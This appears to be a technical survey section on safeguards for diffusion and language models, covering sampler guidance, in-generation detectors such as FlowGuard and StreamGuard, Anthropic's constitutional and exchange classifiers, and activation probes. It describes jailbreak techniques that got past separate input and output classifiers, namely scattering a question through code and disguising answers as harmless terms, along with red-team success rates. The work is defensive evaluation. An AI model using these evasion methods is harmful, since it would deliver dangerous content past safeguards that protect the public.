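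Late guidance fails for different reasons in image samplers and masked language models. An image sampler updates the whole picture at every step, so late guidance can still affect every part of it, but it can usually change only details. A masked language model does not change tokens once it has committed them. If it commits the same number at each step, guidance that starts halfway through can affect only half of the reply. Because the model works roughly from left to right, the half that guidance misses includes the opening.

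Permanent tokens also make early corrections last. In a 50-step image run, by contrast, later steps removed most of a small early correction. A masked model cannot remove a refusal it has already written, but the rest of the reply can still contradict that refusal. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a reply opened with a refusal, then later included a compliant phrase followed by harmful instructions. Guidance that stops after the first quarter affects how the model fills the remaining blanks only through the words already in place.

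Another difference is that the early steps settle an image's layout, which a later change of texture or style can leave intact, whereas in text they mostly settle the opening words. This is why the results look so much like shallow alignment. The masked-text example of the critical-window theorem assumed a random order, in which the first few tokens generated could come from anywhere in the reply.

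Some diffusion language models can revise their tokens if the sampler turns committed tokens back into blanks. Yusuf and colleagues tried this with SADDER by reopening the riskiest token at each guided step. For LLaDA on RealToxicityPrompts, the unsafe rate was 28.3% with reopening and 29.4% without it. But the model ran 47 times per reply instead of 32, and perplexity on harmless text rose from 18.4 to 41.8. The reopening version also scored positions at a different layer, so the comparison isn't exact.

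*Uniform-state* models start from random tokens instead of blanks and can change any token at any step, which makes them more like image generators. A safeguard for these models therefore doesn't have to act before a token is committed. In one such model, UDLM, guidance cut unsafe continuations from 68.5% to 47.4% with SAD and 45.9% with SADDER. The guidance ran at every step, so these results don't show whether early steps matter more in uniform-state models too.

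## Checking the prompt, the partial output or the finished output

Unlike the safeguards described so far, which change what a model generates, a *detector* only decides whether to stop the generation or withhold the result. It doesn't change the outputs it lets through, so its side effects are delay, extra computation and harmless requests being blocked.

Checking the prompt takes little compute but covers only the request, while checking the finished output covers everything but has to wait until generation ends. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues point out in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) that a chatbot service relying on output checks must either make the user wait or display text that may turn out to be harmful. A check during generation has some output to examine and can act before that output is finished, but it has to judge a noisy picture or a half-written reply.

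### FlowGuard: judging an unfinished picture

Most image models remove noise from a compressed version of the picture, called a latent. A separate network, the decoder, then turns the finished latent into pixels. Running the decoder at every check would be slow, so Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWGUARD*, replaced it with a linear formula:

x̂ = W·z + b

Here z is the latent, and the team fitted W and b to bring x̂ as close as possible to the decoder's picture. The result is blurry and measures only 128 pixels a side instead of 1,024, but the main content is recognisable. At a few selected early steps, FlowGuard does the following:

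1. It converts the latent into a small picture with the formula.
2. It applies a low-pass filter, which splits the picture into coarse and fine patterns and discards the fine ones, where noise is most disruptive.
3. A classifier estimates the probability that the finished image will be unsafe.
4. If the probability is 0.5 or more, generation stops. Otherwise it continues to the next selected step.

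A single high score therefore stops the run. The classifier learned first from nearly finished pictures and then from noisier ones, from as early as 40% of the way through a 50-step run. The table shows its performance at the 40% point on generators used in its training and on four others.

| Generator | Used in training | Accuracy | Unsafe images caught | Flagged images that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
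| PixArt | Yes | 87.2% | 93.5% | 84.9% |
| FLUX.1 | Yes | 90.7% | 91.7% | 87.7% |
| FLUX.2 | Yes | 86.8% | 89.7% | 82.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Yes | 86.1% | 89.0% | 86.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Yes | 90.2% | 88.4% | 91.7% |
| SDXL | No | 74.5% | 66.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen-Image | No | 82.9% | 87.1% | 88.7% |
| Z-Image | No | 89.1% | 84.8% | 89.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | No | 80.5% | 65.0% | 85.5% |

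FlowGuard worked well on two of the unfamiliar generators but missed about a third of the unsafe images from the other two. Each new generator also needs its own W and b, though fitting them requires no safety labels.

The average F1 score, which combines the two right-hand columns of the table into one number, rose from about 0.75 at the earliest steps to 0.95 at the end, as the picture became clearer. A detector that flags everything would score 0.67 if half the images were unsafe, so the earliest checks were not much better than that. An ordinary image classifier flagged everything at the 40% point, which supports the earlier warning that a classifier for noisy images has to be trained on them.

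The linear formula cut the check's decoding time from 8.1 seconds to 0.2 and its peak memory by more than 97%. Stopping after 40% of the denoising steps saves the other 60%, but only for images that FlowGuard flags. If it flags 1% of requests, the operator saves 0.6% of total denoising.

False alarms are a bigger concern. The reported figures imply that FlowGuard wrongly flagged about 16 of 200 safe images from Stable Diffusion 3 and 55 of 200 from Qwen-Image. Suppose a service generates 10,000 images, 100 of them unsafe, and the detector performs as it did on Stable Diffusion 3. It would stop 88 unsafe images and 792 safe ones, so nine out of ten stops would be mistakes. The false-alarm rate may be lower on ordinary requests, since the test prompts came from a collection about toxic content. But Yang and colleagues measured accuracy at single steps, and checking several steps gives the detector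 more chances to raise a false alarm. They also did not test prompts designed to evade the detector.

Other detectors use different signals. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) classifies the noise that the network predicts at each step. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) uses the network's cross-attention layers at early steps and was about as accurate as filters on finished images. FlowGuard's developers did not compare it with either method. Han and Lee's learned guidance policy needs a running estimate of safety. To get one, they use the predicted noise to estimate the clean latent, then decode that estimate. FlowGuard decodes the noisy latent directly, so it might benefit from estimating the clean latent first.

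### Judging an unfinished reply

A detector trained on complete replies also does badly on partial ones. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter detector on whole replies and then applied it after every token. It caught 98% of harmful replies, but the share of harmless replies it flagged rose from 7% to 37%. Checking after every token gives the detector hundreds of chances to make a mistake on each reply, often on text that breaks off mid-sentence.

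The team then trained a detector of the same size with labels for individual words as well as whole replies. It caught 97% of harmful replies and flagged 2% of harmless ones. On average, it stopped a harmful reply after 18% of the tokens. The operator can reduce false alarms by requiring several flagged tokens before the detector stops a reply. As the team raised that number, the share of stopped replies that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful replies caught fell from 99% to 91%.

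Kavumba and colleagues trained their detector, StreamGuard, to predict how harmful a partial reply is likely to become. For each partial reply, they had four language models write four continuations each, scored the 16 results for harm and used the average score as the training target. That average estimates the expected harm that Young used to explain shallow alignment. The opening "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but it should get a high score because most continuations would contain some.

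On 813 harmful replies, StreamGuard intervened on time in 92.6%, late in 2.5% and never in 4.9%. "On time" means by the end of the sentence in which the harm began, so the user could still have read most of that sentence. Across six standard tests, StreamGuard's average F1 was 81.9, compared with 83.6 for the best detectors that read the whole reply, so acting early reduced accuracy only slightly. StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% of a set of harmless replies chosen to look suspicious.

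### Separate checks on the prompt and the reply

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) checked both the prompt and the reply as it was generated, to stop Anthropic's Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They used a language model to produce training examples for the classifiers, guided by a written list of permitted and forbidden topics that they call a constitution. After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a threshold.

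The team paid outside testers to look for ways round a prototype, then used a sample of their prompts to compare the defences.

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No safety training | 16% |
| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the undefended model had a low rate, probably because testers often changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards. The comparison doesn't include the output classifier without the input classifier, so it can't show which classifier works better alone. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it unusable.

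A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, was far more practical. It cut the success rate of a separate set of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%, while refusing an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and adding 23.7% to the cost of running the model. But it wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, so people asking about advanced chemistry would be affected more.

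Cutting off a reply partway through can still leave harmful text on the screen. Sharma and colleagues examined what users would have seen before the cut-off and found that the system acted too late in 1.17% of attacks. A software error in the prototype also let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply.

### Judging the answer together with its question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two kinds of attack that exploited separate checks on the prompt and the output. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful question through a harmless-looking document, such as a computer program, and asks the model to assemble and answer it. In the other, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". The output classifier doesn't see the prompt, which explains the code,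 so the answer looks like cooking advice.

Their solution is an *exchange classifier*, which reads the prompt first and then checks the reply alongside the prompt as the model writes it. This lets it connect the "flavorings" to the chemicals they stand for. It can also recognise a scattered question that it missed in the prompt, since the model often reassembles the question at the start of its reply.

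The table compares this classifier with the older design and two successors, described below, that use less compute. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Compute is shown relative to the older design.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
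| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per query as the separate classifiers and refused about half as much ordinary traffic. The explanation is convincing, but the vulnerability counts are small. If the two designs were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to check replies than the separate classifiers did, which may account for some of the improvement.

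The exchange classifier also took longer to break. Testers found four attacks on the separate classifiers that worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

### Screening everything cheaply

The exchange classifier was the most expensive of the four systems. To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller one reads every conversation and passes on only the suspicious ones, so the average cost is

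c₁ + q·c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two classifiers and q is the share of traffic passed on. With c₁ a third of c₂ and q about 10%, the pair costs 43% as much as running the larger classifier on everything. Newer models and more efficient software provided much of the rest of the saving in the table.

This arrangement also makes false alarms less harmful, because a false alarm from the first classifier leads to a second check rather than a refusal. The operator can therefore set the first classifier to flag far more requests than if it blocked them itself. FlowGuard's error rates would be easier to accept in this role. But an attack that the first classifier misses never reaches the second, so the first still has to catch nearly every attack.

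The final system replaces the smaller classifier with a linear probe on Claude's own activations. This probe runs at every token, whereas Any-Depth Alignment reads its probe at an inserted header. The probe adds negligible computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. It worked best when it used every layer, so this kind of monitor doesn't require choosing a layer, a choice that makes steering difficult.

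If a harmless opening appears in both harmful and harmless conversations, ordinary training pushes the probe's score for it towards 50%. The team therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, which lets it rate the opening as harmless until harm appears. StreamGuard, by contrast, tries to predict the harm before it appears. Averaging the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training reduced false alarms from isolated spikes.

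In a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of them, so the system would have refused 0.05% of all conversations. The system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *next generation constitutional classifiers*.

Google tested a similar design in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). A probe decides the clear cases, and a more expensive language model handles those where the probe's score falls between two thresholds. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to the language model, which raises the cost.

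### When two checks make the same mistakes

Suppose a service uses two checks, each of which misses 10% of attacks, and blocks anything that either one flags. If their errors are independent, the second check catches 90% of what the first one misses, and only 1% of attacks get through. If both checks miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing, and 10% get through. In general, the share that gets through is

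m² + ρ·m·(1 − m)

where m is the share each check misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, it is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 attacks, 55 would succeed instead of 10.

A weaker check can therefore be the better addition. If the second check missed 20% of attacks but its errors were independent of the first one's, only 2% would get through both. The errors of the separate input and output classifiers were not independent. Each read only half of the conversation, so a prompt that hid the question and asked for a coded answer could get past both.

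Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. They tested combinations of the probe and classifiers on about 7,000 stored conversations from earlier attempts to get around safeguards. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger external classifier gave the lowest attack success rate. This worked much better than pairing that classifier with a smaller external one, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run. The final system uses nearly the same average for conversations that reach its second stage.

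The team chose the best weights for each pair using the same conversations it tested on, which slightly inflates the results, although equal weights did almost as well. More importantly, these attacks were not aimed at the combined system. An attacker who can test prompts against both checks will keep the ones that evade both, and detectors that read internal activations can also be evaded. The 1,700 hours that testers spent attacking the final system are therefore better evidence of its security than the correlations.
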